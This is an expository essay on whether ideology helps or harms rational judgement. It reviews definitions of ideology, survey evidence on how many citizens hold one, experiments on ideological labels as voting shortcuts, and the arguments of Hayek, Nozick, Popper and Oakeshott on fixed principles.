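# Does Ideology Improve or Degrade Rational Decision-Making? The Arguments and the Evidence

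## What "ideology" and "rational" mean in this question

An ideology, in the most common academic sense, is a set of beliefs and values that a group shares about how society works and ought to work, and that guides what its members think and do. Liberalism, socialism, conservatism and nationalism are examples. Psychologists, political scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about how ideology affects a person's judgement. Some think it helps, because few people have time to study every tax proposal and a general outlook lets them reach a view on things they know little about. Others think it mostly leads people to see what they expected to see. A separate dispute is whether people can organise a strike, a party or a revolution without a shared ideology. An answer to one dispute may not settle the other, because a belief might be wrong about the facts and still hold a movement together.

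Part of the disagreement is only about words, because "ideology" and "rational" each have several meanings. Someone who chooses convenient definitions of both can win the argument before looking at any evidence.

### Three uses of "ideology"

The word "ideology" began around 1800 as the French liberal Antoine Destutt de Tracy's name for a science of ideas, which he wanted to trace errors to their source and so help people escape them. Napoleon turned it into an insult for dreamers who would govern by abstract theory and ignore experience. McGrath (2025), in *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*, follows three later traditions: one that kept Napoleon's complaint about zealots, one that runs through Marx, and one in the social sciences. She thinks people have done a good deal of damage to political argument by slipping between these meanings.

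Social scientists mostly use "ideology" broadly, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan follows them. *The Explanatory Power of Ideology* (Buchanan 2025) defines an ideology as a "shared evaluative map of the social world". A political ideology typically marks out who "we" and "they" are and who may rightly hold power. Buchanan wants the broad sense because he thinks ideologies can stir people to revolt as well as keep them quiet. His definition allows for false beliefs but doesn't require them. *Ideology and armed conflict* (Leader Maynard 2019) finds other scholars converging on similar definitions, including one by the political theorist Michael Freeden that covers political thinking "loose or rigid". Critics worry that such a broad definition makes it trivially true that ideology matters, since every political actor then has one. Leader Maynard replies that everyone has a personality too,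 yet theories built on personality have made limited headway in political science. That seems a good answer, since the broad definition leaves open whether an ideology guides people well, or guides them at all.

Marx and Friedrich Engels held that the ruling ideas of any age are the ideas of its ruling class. In an 1893 letter, Engels wrote that the ideologist thinks with a "false consciousness", unaware of the economic forces behind his own thoughts. McGrath points out that this makes the thinker wrong about where his ideas come from, but the ideas themselves may be true. Later critics in this tradition mostly dropped that distinction. *Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) describes a usage in which an ideology misrepresents society in a way that sustains an unjust order. The belief that poor people are poor because they lack self-discipline would be an example, especially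 when poor people hold it themselves.

In *A Psychology of Ideology*, the psychologist Leor Zmigrod (2022) defines ideology by how people think. In her account, the doctrinal part of ideological thinking is rigid adherence to a doctrine and resistance to changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. The relational part is favouring fellow adherents and being hostile to outsiders. People think this way to different degrees, and the doctrine may be religious or secular, left or right, true or false. The definition suits laboratory studies because researchers can look for the same rigidity in tasks unrelated to politics.

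If ideological thinking means resistance to evidence, then it impairs the handling of evidence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. An adherent might still hold true beliefs, but only through luck in the choice of doctrine. The later critical use also makes distortion part of the meaning, along with harm to the people at the bottom, though those at the top may benefit greatly. McGrath's own proposal, that "ideology" names an epistemic vice (a bad habit in forming beliefs), likewise makes ideology impair judgement by definition.

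Someone who studies fanaticism or oppression may need a narrow definition of ideology. But writers go wrong when they apply a conclusion that follows from a narrow definition to everyone with a political outlook. Even Buchanan's definition has some of this problem, because it includes "belief-management mechanisms" whose main function is to protect core beliefs from contrary evidence. It is safer to leave those mechanisms out and define ideology as a shared set of beliefs and values about society that guides judgement and action. Whether its holders shield it from evidence can then be tested.

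### Content, firmness and party loyalty

A person can have an ideology without being dogmatic or partisan, though the three often occur together. For example, a hypothetical voter named Nora thinks that inherited wealth explains most inequality and that the state should correct it, and she applies this ideology to schools, taxes and housing. But she isn't dogmatic, since she reads people who disagree with her and changed her mind about rent control after doing so. She also isn't partisan, since she has voted for three different parties.

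A person can be dogmatic or partisan without having an ideology. Dogmatism means holding a belief so firmly that contrary evidence changes it little. If Nora had no general views about society and no party, but was certain that a new bypass would ruin the shops in her town whatever reports from similar towns showed, she would be dogmatic. If she instead voted as her parents did and was delighted when their party won, but could not say what it planned to do about taxes and would happily accept someone else's account, she would be a partisan with no general picture of society and no doctrine to defend.

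Real people combine ideology, stubbornness and party loyalty. If a lifelong party member with strong socialist convictions excuses a scandal on her own side, we can't tell from the excuse alone whether it came from her beliefs, her stubbornness or her loyalty. A fair test of ideology has to hold stubbornness and loyalty constant.

### How many people have an ideology

Researchers studying the effects of ideology also have to find people who have one. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that most citizens do. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) looked for "constraint", meaning how well one of a person's opinions can be used to predict the others. An American politician known for tax-cutting, for example, would probably oppose new welfare programmes too. He expected such links to be weak among ordinary voters. Interviewers in 1956 had asked a national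 sample what they liked and disliked about the parties and presidential candidates, and Converse sorted the replies into five levels.

| Level | How people judged parties and candidates | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | By an abstract yardstick, almost always liberal against conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologue | With some mention of such a yardstick, but little reliance on it or a doubtful grasp of it | 9% |
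| Group interest | By who would gain or lose, such as farmers, workers or big business | 42% |
| Nature of the times | By the war, peace, boom or slump they associated with a party, or by one narrow policy | 24% |
| No issue content | By habit or the candidate's character, or not at all | 22.5% |

Four years later interviewers went back and asked what "liberal" and "conservative" meant. About 37 percent could give the terms no meaning, and 17 percent gave one that Converse considered broad. Many of the rest thought the difference was about spending or saving money. One man in the study called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men against the rich, but he also felt strongly that government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

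Later tests of whether people have ideologies do not depend on fluent speech, as Converse's arguably did. This matters because a person may have a workable picture of society but lack the vocabulary to describe it. Many philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) notes, accept that an ideology may exist only in clichés and fragments of stories. In *Uses & Abuses of Ideology in Political Psychology*, Kalmoe (2018) used decades of American election surveys, sorted respondents by political knowledge, and checked whether their answers were consistent with one another and stable over time. Between 1990 and 1992, people's first placement of themselves on the liberal–conservative scale accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in their second among the least knowledgeable 18 percent, compared with 60 percent among the most knowledgeable 14 percent. Attachment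 to a party was far steadier, at 44 percent in the bottom group and 73 percent in the top. Kalmoe concludes that, on a generous reading, roughly 20 to 30 percent of citizens qualify as ideologues.

The psychologist John Jost, by contrast, argues that most Americans do think in ideologically meaningful terms, because most will place themselves on the liberal-conservative scale when asked and their placements match their votes. In his figures, 72 to 83 percent of voters in the four outer liberal and conservative categories voted as their label would predict. Kalmoe does not dispute these percentages, but answers that those four categories contain only 28 percent of voters, while the matching categories on a scale of party attachment contain 62 percent and predict votes better.

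Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, recoded interviews from several elections and put the share of Americans with a well-developed belief system at 23 percent in 1980 and 38 percent in 2016. He included "policy wonks", who discuss at least three distinct policies without using any overarching concept and who are, by his account, as knowledgeable and consistent as people who talk in terms of left and right. Even by this broader measure, only 44 percent of those who voted in 2016 had a well-developed belief system.

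This matters for a large body of research, because the usual way to measure ideology is to ask people to place themselves between left and right. An experiment might find, for example, that self-described liberals and self-described conservatives are both biased. The label summarises a worked-out view of society for some of these participants, but for others it is close to a guess, or a second name for their party. Kalmoe reports that 51 percent of Americans in 2016 had an ideological label that matched their party. Averaging over all participants overstates the role of ideology for most people and understates it for the well-informed. Samples of students and other volunteers distort the results further, because they often know more about politics than the public does. Kalmoe recommends analysing people with different levels of knowledge separately and testing party attachment as a rival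 explanation. These steps still don't measure how firmly people hold their views, since a person can be at the far end of a scale and still be open to argument.

### Two kinds of rationality

Philosophers usually distinguish two meanings of "rational." A person is epistemically rational if she forms beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumentally rational if she chooses what best serves her own goals, given her beliefs. A campaign volunteer who overrates her candidate's chances has made an epistemic mistake, but the mistake may serve her goals if it keeps her knocking on doors.

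The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes ideologies that undermine knowledge from ideologies that undermine their holders' interests. Its example of the second kind is a suburban driver who votes for a mayor because the mayor praises car culture and promises to cut public transport. Fewer buses will mean more cars on the road and a slower drive to work. But the vote harms the driver's interests only if he most wants a quick journey. If he cares more about seeing his way of life honoured, the vote was sensible. Because an ideology consists partly of values, it helps set the goals by which the choice is judged. An observer who substitutes other goals, such as income, is no longer judging whether the choice served the chooser's own goals.

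Researchers score judgement against several standards. The oldest is logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All subsidies cost money; this scheme costs money; so this scheme is a subsidy" is invalid, however one feels about subsidies. A related standard is consistency. Converse observed that nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance at once, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener than others on cutting taxes.

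For evidence that falls short of proof the standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

The odds beforehand express the person's prior, the probability she gives the claim before seeing the evidence. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the claim is that a higher minimum wage reduces employment in some region, and a study's result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour (80 percent) should move to 12 to 1 (about 92 percent). Someone who began at 1 to 4 (20 percent) should move to 3 to 4 (about 43 percent). Both have followed the rule, but they still disagree because it determines only how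 much they change their odds, and they started from different ones. A person who began at 1,000 to 1 and met a study pointing equally strongly the other way should drop only from 99.9 percent to 99.7, which looks like stubbornness to an observer. Judging whether someone has reasoned well here therefore requires knowing both where she started and how strong the evidence was.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success over many judgements. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred different events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster who gives every candidate in many two-way races a 50 percent chance will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone predict the winners. For choices, the corresponding test is whether they fit the person's own goals. A researcher can ask a voter what she wants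 from a government and how much each thing matters to her, work out which candidate best fits those priorities, and see whether she picked that candidate.

### Better or worse than what?

Whether ideology improves or degrades decision-making depends on what it is compared with, and people who argue about ideology often don't specify the comparison. Writers contrast ideology with an impartial condition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the nature of that condition among the field's standing disagreements.

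Whether ideology helps the first Nora, who now has one evening to decide how to vote in a referendum on rent control, depends on what it is compared with. She will nearly always do worse than a Nora who has read every housing study ever published and weighed each of them correctly, but so would a voter using any other method that fits in an evening. She may well do better than a Nora who has no framework at all. Converse's interviews include people who came close to having none, and many of them credited a party with the prosperity that happened to coincide with its time in office, or went by the candidate's family life. If she is compared with a Nora who has the opposite ideology, the result depends on which outlook happens to be nearer the truth about rents, and it could reverse at the next referendum.

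Whoever scores the decisions has also grown up in a society with its own ideologies. Buchanan and Levinson raise this problem for critics who claim to see through the ideology around them, asking how they know that their own standards of good reasoning have escaped it. They suggest studying people who did escape, such as the first British abolitionists, who recognised that slavery was wrong even though racist beliefs surrounded them. The idea is promising, but we count the abolitionists as a success because we already agree with them. The problem is much smaller for factual predictions. If someone predicts that rents in the city will rise by more than five percent next year, scorers of any politics can check the figure. But if people disagree about whether a rent is fair, no later figure will settle who judged well.

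## Ideology as a shortcut for people with little information

The economist Anthony Downs made the best-known case for ideology as an aid to judgement. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), he argued that most voters would waste their time if they studied every policy, and that ideologies let them choose reasonably well without doing so.

### Downs's argument

Downs starts with a voter who wants to elect the party that would benefit her most. To find out which party that is, she would have to learn what each one plans to do about taxes, schools, defence and much else, and how each plan would affect her. Even if the information is free, reading it and thinking about it take time.

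The return on that time is small, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Roughly:

value of studying = chance that her vote decides the election × gain to her if the better party wins × increase in her chance of picking that party

Suppose a voter has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, a win by the better party is worth $10,000 to her, and a month of reading would raise her chance of picking that party from 60 to 90 percent. The month is then worth about a third of a cent to her. She has much more reason to read if she also cares about her fellow citizens, since the better party may be worth billions of dollars to all of them together. But nobody has time to study everything, so even a public-spirited voter needs a shortcut.

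A voter can save the effort of studying each policy by comparing parties' ideologies. Downs used "ideology" to mean a party's public picture of a good society and how to build one. If parties that believe in a large welfare state also tend to favour higher taxes and stronger unions, a voter who knows a party's position on welfare can guess its positions on taxes and unions. She doesn't need an organised belief system of her own, which few people have, but she does need to know which party's picture she prefers.

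The shortcut works only if parties behave as their ideologies suggest. Downs thought they had good reason to, because voters stop trusting a party whose promises are a poor guide to its conduct. But he also thought two parties competing for the same voters in the middle would move towards each other and blur their positions. So his theory implies that ideological labels will be better guides in some elections than in others.

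Downs's voter lacks facts about the parties but has a fair idea of how the world works. In *Shared Mental Models* (1994), the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North dropped the second assumption and considered problems where people don't know what outcomes are possible, let alone how likely each one is. More facts are not much use to a person facing such a problem until she has a mental model, a picture of what causes what. If rents rose after a city capped them, for example, she needs a model to judge whether the cap caused the rise or merely failed to stop it. People take much of their model from those around them. Denzau and North called such shared models an ideology when they both explain the world and prescribe how to arrange it.

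In their account, an ideology saves a voter time, and she also needs one to use the facts she has. But it can stay wrong for a long time. People correct their models when they see the results of their choices, as when someone buys bad fish and finds out that evening. A voter has less chance to correct hers because she never sees what the losing party would have done.

### How reliable a label has to be

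Suppose Nora has to choose between two council candidates, one labelled left and the other right. She cares equally about ten issues and knows nothing about the candidates except their labels. If the labels are 70 percent reliable, meaning that a candidate has a 70 percent chance of taking the label's usual side on any given issue, she will guess seven of each candidate's ten stands correctly on average. If they are only 50 percent reliable, her guesses will be no more accurate than coin tosses.

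But Nora only has to pick the candidate who agrees with her more often. That is easier than knowing every stand, because a wrong guess on one issue often doesn't change which candidate that is. The table gives her chances if she votes for the left candidate, assuming that each candidate departs from the label independently on each issue. In the remaining cases, the two candidates agree with her equally often.

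| Reliability of the labels | Stands guessed correctly, out of ten | Nora takes the left side on all ten issues | Nora takes the left side on six and the right side on four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Better candidate over 99.9%, worse under 0.1% | Better 81%, worse 6% |
| 70% | 7 | Better 95%, worse 2% | Better 56%, worse 26% |
| 60% | 6 | Better 76%, worse 13% | Better 48%, worse 34% |
| 50% | 5 | Better 41%, worse 41% | Better 41%, worse 41% |

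Even a mediocre label helps Nora choose well if she agrees with the left about everything, but she needs a very good one if her views are mixed. With a label that is 70 percent reliable, she ends up with the worse candidate about a quarter of the time.

The table also somewhat overstates how useful labels are, because real candidates tend to depart from their side's positions on several related issues at once. A left-wing candidate whose campaign depends on landlords may side with the right on rents, zoning and property tax, and the errors from relying on the label then do not cancel out.

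Real labels vary a good deal in how well they predict parties' positions on particular issues. *Heuristic Inference and the Left-Right* (Lee, Santoso and Stevenson, 2026), a study of how voters decide where parties stand, reviews an earlier comparison of sixteen Western democracies between 1992 and 2004, in which parties' left-right positions had mostly middling correlations with their positions on particular issues. In Sweden, where one would expect the link to be strong, voters who knew the most about parties' left-right positions were only 17 percent better at ordering the parties on narrower issues than voters who knew the least. More recent work finds higher correlations in countries and periods where the parties are polarised.

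### Measuring a correct vote

To test whether shortcuts help, researchers need a way to tell good votes from bad ones without imposing their own politics. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed calling a vote "correct" if the person would have cast it with full information about the candidates. They had people vote in a mock election, then showed them everything about two of the candidates and asked whether they would change their vote. About two-thirds had voted correctly by this standard.

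That method is slow, so Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, used a calculation instead. They took each voter's opinions from a questionnaire and the candidates' stands from the ratings of seven experts. If a voter had looked up an attribute, such as the stand on crime, for at least two candidates, they assumed it mattered to her and counted it for every candidate. They scored each attribute from −1 (she would dislike it) to +1 (she would like it) and averaged each candidate's scores. They defined the correct vote as one for the candidate with the highest average. The two methods agreed in over 74 percent of cases.

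The mock elections were meant to be as overwhelming as real ones. The 657 participants, all American adults who were not then in college, watched headings such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scroll continuously down a screen. They could click on a heading to read more, but other headings went by while they read. Now and then a twenty-second campaign advertisement took over the screen. Easily found information, such as poll results, came up more often than detailed policy, in proportions taken from newspaper coverage of the 1988 presidential campaign. Participants voted first in a party primary and then in a general election.

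Lau and Redlawsk tracked five shortcuts: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll standing and appearance. They counted someone as relying on a shortcut if she looked up that kind of information early and often. Nearly everyone used all five to some extent. In the primaries, heavy use of shortcuts raised the probability of a correct vote by 20 percent among politically sophisticated voters, but lowered it by almost 21 percent among the less sophisticated. This is a problem for Downs's argument, which was meant to explain how people who know little can still choose well.

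But this analysis pools the shortcuts, so it doesn't show the effect of ideology alone. Some of the shortcuts were of little use in these elections. The experimenters gave all the candidates similar poll numbers to keep them in contention, and the candidates' looks varied less than they would in races for lesser offices. Sophisticated voters relied more on ideology and endorsements and less on appearance, so they may have done better partly because they picked better shortcuts.

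The evidence on ideology by itself is more favourable. Participants who looked up candidates' general philosophies guessed more accurately where the candidates stood on issues the participants had not researched, even after Lau and Redlawsk adjusted for political sophistication. In primaries with four candidates, they also looked up fewer issue stands. Downs would predict this, but the group was small (110 people for the accuracy result), and guessing candidates' stands more accurately does not guarantee a better vote.

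### Does a shortcut work better for people who know more?

Bower-Bir and D'Amico (2013), in *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions*, thought the result about sophistication made no sense. A shortcut is a simple rule, and people who can't name the Speaker of the House can follow "vote for your party's candidate" as easily as people who can. Knowledge might help people choose among shortcuts, they reasoned, but it shouldn't make the chosen shortcut work better. They tested this for two rules, voting by party and voting by the candidate's personal image, using surveys of more than 3,000 voters from the four American presidential elections from 1996 to 2008.

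Their results fitted this view. Following the party rule raised the chance of a correct vote by about 40 percentage points for voters at every level of political knowledge, and following the image rule raised it by about 20. The effect of the party rule did seem to depend on the candidates, adding only about 20 points when they were ideologically close and 40 when they were far apart.

I put less weight on these numbers than on the argument behind them. Bower-Bir and D'Amico counted people as using the party rule only if they had voted for their own party. Because a party match is also one of the criteria for a correct vote, some of the rule's measured benefit comes from how they defined its use. Their estimate of how knowledge changes the benefit is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The finding about context is based on only four elections, and the paper's regression table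 shows the opposite sign from its text and graph.

Five years earlier, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk used similar surveys in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* but reached a different conclusion about knowledge. They estimated that about 75 percent of voters chose correctly on average between 1972 and 2004, with a low of under 51 percent in 1980. In the five elections from 1988 to 2004, the probability of a correct vote among strong partisans rose from 0.27 for those with the least political knowledge to 0.62 for those with the most. Knowledge made almost no difference among people with no party.

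The two studies may disagree because they define the use of a shortcut differently. Lau and colleagues counted the party cue as available to any strong partisan, even one who voted for the other side. Bower-Bir and D'Amico counted a partisan who voted for the other side as not having used the cue. If knowledge mainly helps people recognise when their party's candidate is the better one for them, the second definition would hide much of that benefit.

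The studies agree about the effects of context, and the earlier one provides the better evidence. Lau and colleagues found that a correct vote was about 12 percent more likely when the main candidates were ideologically distinct, and about 12 percent less likely when a serious third candidate ran. Heavy campaigning in a voter's state increased the likelihood about as much as distinct candidates did. But both studies measured attachment to a party rather than ideology. Testing the ideological shortcut requires varying the ideological label while holding the party fixed.

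### Experiments on left and right labels

*Voters use left and right political labels as mental shortcuts* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Canadian experiment by the political scientists Sarah Lachance and Clareta Treger. They showed 983 voters pairs of invented candidates, all from the centrist Liberal Party, each with a position on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Half the voters also saw where the candidates stood on government deficits, climate action, immigration and vaccine mandates.

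Voters preferred candidates whose label was close to their own, and the preference was about as strong when they also saw policy details. If people used labels only to save themselves the trouble of learning about policies, the details should have weakened that preference. Voters may still have used the label to judge where candidates stood on the many issues that weren't listed. But Treger suggests that people may also be responding to what a label symbolises, such as values or belonging to a group, which Downs's argument doesn't account for.

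The results for voters who saw no policies offer some support for Downs. Those whose preferences were entirely right-leaning were eleven percentage points more likely to choose a candidate labelled right or centre-right than those whose preferences were entirely left-leaning. So they inferred something about policy from the label, though the effect is modest.

More troubling, 43 percent of the voters who called themselves right-leaning supported mostly left-leaning policies on the four issues. More than half of them would have increased the deficit to spend more on social services. When a voter's label doesn't match her views, the candidate nearest to her label may be the one who disagrees with her most about policy. She is worse off than Nora with mixed views, because Nora at least knew which side she agreed with more often.

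Lee and colleagues studied what leads people to call a party left or right. In 2019 they showed about 1,000 people in each of Canada, Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom a series of invented parties, and asked them to place each one on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. The descriptions varied at random. A party might support or oppose limits on immigration, say that cultural diversity strengthens or weakens the nation, cooperate often or seldom with an existing party, or have strong or weak support among union households.

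A party's broad values and choice of allies most affected where people placed it on the left-right scale, followed by its particular policies and then the groups that supported it. Policies mattered more where people saw the parties as far apart. In Denmark, for example, people placed a party that favoured limits on non-Western immigration almost two points further right than one that opposed them. Cooperation mattered less where parties worked together across the left-right divide. Germany's main centre-right and centre-left parties had governed together for ten of the previous fourteen years, and news that an invented party worked with one of them moved German placements about half as far as news of cooperation with the leading parties did elsewhere. People seem to have recognised which signals were informative in their own country.

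But this was mostly true of people who followed politics. In Canada, Denmark and the United Kingdom, particular policies had no detectable effect on where roughly the least sophisticated 40 percent placed a party. Everything in the descriptions explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in those people's answers, against about 30 percent among the most sophisticated. If they used anything, it was mostly which parties worked together. People in the experiment had to infer a party's label from its stands, and Downs's voter does the reverse. Still, someone who doesn't connect limits on immigration with the right is unlikely to infer them when she hears that a party is right-wing.

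### When the shortcut works

Downs was right that an ideological label can replace a great deal of study, but it helps people who follow politics more than the poorly informed voters he had in mind. A label is useful to a voter if parties keep to their ideologies and differ from one another, if she knows what the labels mean, and if her own opinions roughly match one of the ideologies. People who follow politics meet the last two conditions much more often than people who don't. A voter with little information and mixed opinions may do better to look up the two issues she cares about most, or to follow the endorsement of a group she knows well. The label also has to distinguish the candidates. In a primary, a party label is nearly useless because all the candidates share it, but an ideological label can still help.

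Even where all this holds, the shortcut only helps people vote in line with the preferences they already have. Correct voting is a measure of instrumental rationality, and the "full information" in its definition covers the candidates but not whether their policies would work. Lau and Redlawsk had good reason to leave that out, since including it would have required them to settle many disputes in economics before they could score votes. But it means that a person can consistently vote correctly on the basis of false beliefs about what policies would do.

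Suppose Nora wants lower rents and believes that a strict cap will bring them. A reliable label leads her to the candidate who will introduce the cap. But if the cap discourages building and leaves the city with fewer homes and higher rents, she would have done better with a label that misled her about which candidate supported it.

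## Ideology as a fixed principle that guards against case-by-case error

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have expected Nora's mistake about the rent cap. If the council caps rents, she can meet the tenants who now pay less, but she can't meet the people who would have lived in the homes that builders decided not to build. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek argued that people who judge every such measure on its merits will keep making this mistake. He thought they would do better to follow a firm principle, even when it seems to give the wrong answer. Downs's voter used an ideology to save time studying, but Hayek's argument would apply even to someone with plenty of time.

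### Hayek's argument

Hayek used "ideology" to mean a set of principles. The central principle of his own ideology was that the state should use coercion only to enforce general rules that apply to everybody. He argued that freedom is valuable largely because it lets people do things that nobody predicted, so when the state forbids something, nobody can say what it has prevented. If a city stops issuing taxi licences to protect drivers' incomes, for example, officials can measure those incomes, but they can't count the passengers who would have used a cheaper service that someone would otherwise have started.

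An official who weighs only what she can foresee will therefore count most of a restriction's benefits but only some of its harms. Because her errors favor restriction, she will regulate too much, even though each decision looks reasonable when she makes it. If she were equally likely to err in either direction, the total amount of regulation would be about right, though some of it would be in the wrong places.

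Hayek quotes an earlier version of this argument by the jurist A. V. Dicey, who thought that only a "presumption or prejudice in favour of individual liberty" could offset the error. Hayek went further, writing that a successful defence of freedom "must therefore be dogmatic" and must reject some measures even when nobody can point to a particular harm they would do.

Hayek also thought that one intervention leads to others. If a council caps rents, landlords may stop doing repairs, so the council hires inspectors. Landlords may then start selling their flats, so the council restricts sales. By then people have also got used to the council managing housing. Hayek denied that this process was inevitable, but he thought people without firm principles would rarely stop it.

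Hayek's claim that the benefits of intervention are easier to see than the harms fits rent caps and taxi licences, but for some measures the benefits are harder to see. If a pollution limit closes a factory, everyone knows who lost their jobs, but the people who would have developed lung disease never find out that they were spared. An official who counted only the visible effects would then approve too few restrictions, and Hayek's reasoning would support a firm principle in favour of regulation. To reach his own principle, he has to add that the hidden effects of intervention are mostly bad. That claim is part of his ideology, so it can't independently support it.

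The official can also correct for a known error without refusing all exceptions. If hidden costs are usually about as large as visible ones, she can double the visible costs before she decides. A measure with benefits of $10 million and visible costs of $3 million would still pass, while one with the same benefits and visible costs of $7 million would fail. An absolute rule rejects both and gives up a net benefit of $4 million on the first. Hayek could reply that nobody knows the right multiplier, but then nobody knows that it is high enough to rule out every measure either. Some hidden costs can also be estimated, for example by comparing what happened to buildings under a rent cap and to similar buildings outside it.

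So the argument from hidden harms supports Dicey's presumption better than it supports Hayek's dogmatism. To justify refusing every exception, Hayek has to rely on his second argument, that exceptions lead to more exceptions.

### What a principle does for the person who holds it

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that one purpose of principles is to help a person resist temptation. According to Wikipedia's summary of the book, a temptation is a preference that someone holds only briefly and that differs from what she wants before and after.

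Suppose a senator believes in free speech, and a group she despises plans a march the week after a terrorist attack. A month earlier she would have defended the group's right to march, and a month later she will again, but this week she wants to ban the march. Judged alone, the ban may seem to do more good than harm. But if she has a principle against such bans, giving in now gives her reason to expect that she will give in next time, so she has to weigh the satisfaction of one ban against the loss of the whole policy.

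Nozick also thought that principles filter out reasons that shouldn't count. If the senator has to state a rule that she would apply equally to marchers she admires, she can't use her dislike of this group as a reason. Similarly, judges who must justify their rulings by general principles find it harder to favour a litigant they like.

These benefits depend on the principle being better than the impulse it blocks. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to return Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to his owner. He sees his sympathy for Jim as a temptation and is ashamed of giving in to it. A firmer commitment to his town's principles would have helped him ignore that sympathy, which was the most important consideration. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than a bad morality.

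### Bias and variance

Hayek and Nozick both describe judgement that goes wrong in a predictable direction, because of hidden costs or because of temptation. There is also a statistical argument for firm principles, and it applies even to someone whose judgement has no such lean. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use it to explain why simple rules sometimes predict better than methods that take in more information. Leaving aside random variation that no method could predict, it rests on this equation:

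expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average of a person's estimates is from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates scatter around that average, measured as the square of their standard deviation.

Suppose a new tax on landlords would raise rents by 2 percent, and two advisers have to estimate the effect. The first has no theory and reports whatever the latest study found. Such studies are right on average, but their results have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between −1 and 5 percent. Her bias is 0 and her expected squared error is 3², or 9.

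The second adviser firmly believes a theory that predicts the tax will raise rents by 5 percent, and she adjusts that figure only a third of the way towards the study's result. Her estimates average 4 percent, which gives her a bias of 2 percentage points. A misleading study affects her only a third as much as it affects the first adviser, so her standard deviation is 1 point. Her expected squared error is 2² + 1², or 5, which is lower than that of the adviser without a theory, even though her theory is wrong.

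Her advantage disappears as evidence accumulates. If each adviser uses the average of several independent studies, their errors are:

| Number of studies | Adviser with no theory | Adviser with a firm theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.11 |

With nine studies, the first adviser's standard deviation and error both fall to 1. The second adviser's error can't fall below 4 as long as she gives her theory the same weight, because more studies don't remove her bias. She could do better by relying less on her theory as studies come in.

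Gigerenzer and Brighton report that simple rules outperform more complex methods in many settings. In one set of twenty prediction problems, such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, researchers compared two simple rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates a weight for each clue. Regression best matched the data it was fitted to, but both simple rules were better at predicting new cases. One of them, called take-the-best, goes through the clues from most to least reliable, decides by the first one that favours either option, and ignores the rest. It used 2.4 clues on average, while regression used 7.7.

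Another study compared the rule of dividing money equally among all available investments with fourteen methods for calculating the best mix. Those methods used ten years of market data, but none consistently earned better returns than equal division.

These results do not support ideology in general. Take-the-best uses past cases to determine which clue to trust most, whereas people with an ideology often decide which clue matters before they have looked at any cases. Equal division works without any opinion about which investments are good. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment in which take-the-best did worse than a more complicated version of itself. They describe every rule as a bet on the environment in which someone uses it, and political forecasters who apply one big theory to everything have often predicted poorly.

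The statistical argument also differs from Hayek's in how much additional evidence weakens the case for a fixed principle. The adviser without a theory is right on average but erratic, so more studies help her. Hayek's official errs in one direction, and more studies don't correct that if they all measure the same visible effects. A defender who relies on the statistical argument should therefore become more willing to judge cases individually as evidence accumulates, while one who relies on Hayek's can keep to the principle until someone measures the hidden costs.

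### Popper's and Oakeshott's objections

The philosopher Karl Popper thought reformers should learn from experience case by case. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued against redesigning society from a blueprint, because when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He favoured small reforms aimed at specific evils such as unemployment or disease. A government can compare the results of such a reform with what it expected, and reverse it if it fails.

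Hayek agreed that improvements probably have to come piecemeal, but he thought the steps needed common principles to guide them. He argued that an experiment shows only whether a measure fits into the existing system, and that the same measure may work differently once other things have changed. This is a problem for small trials. If one district caps rents, builders can move to the next, so the trial will provide little evidence about a national cap. But the problem is at least as serious for Hayek's principles, since they rest on experience of earlier societies, which differed from ours in more ways than two districts differ from each other.

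Popper's method has more trouble with hidden costs, because a government that compares expected results with observed ones will still miss the taxi service that nobody started. It can reduce the problem by comparing places that adopted a measure with similar places that didn't. Popper's approach allows this comparison, but a principle without exceptions would prevent it. If every city refused to cap rents, nobody would find out what a cap does under present conditions.

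The philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947) argued in *Rationalism in Politics* that every skilled activity involves both technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, and practical knowledge, which they acquire only by practising alongside someone who already does it well. A cookery book contains only the technical part. He thought that an ideology, like a cookery book, is a "formalized abridgment" of a tradition, and that people who have only the abridgment lack the practical knowledge they need to use it.

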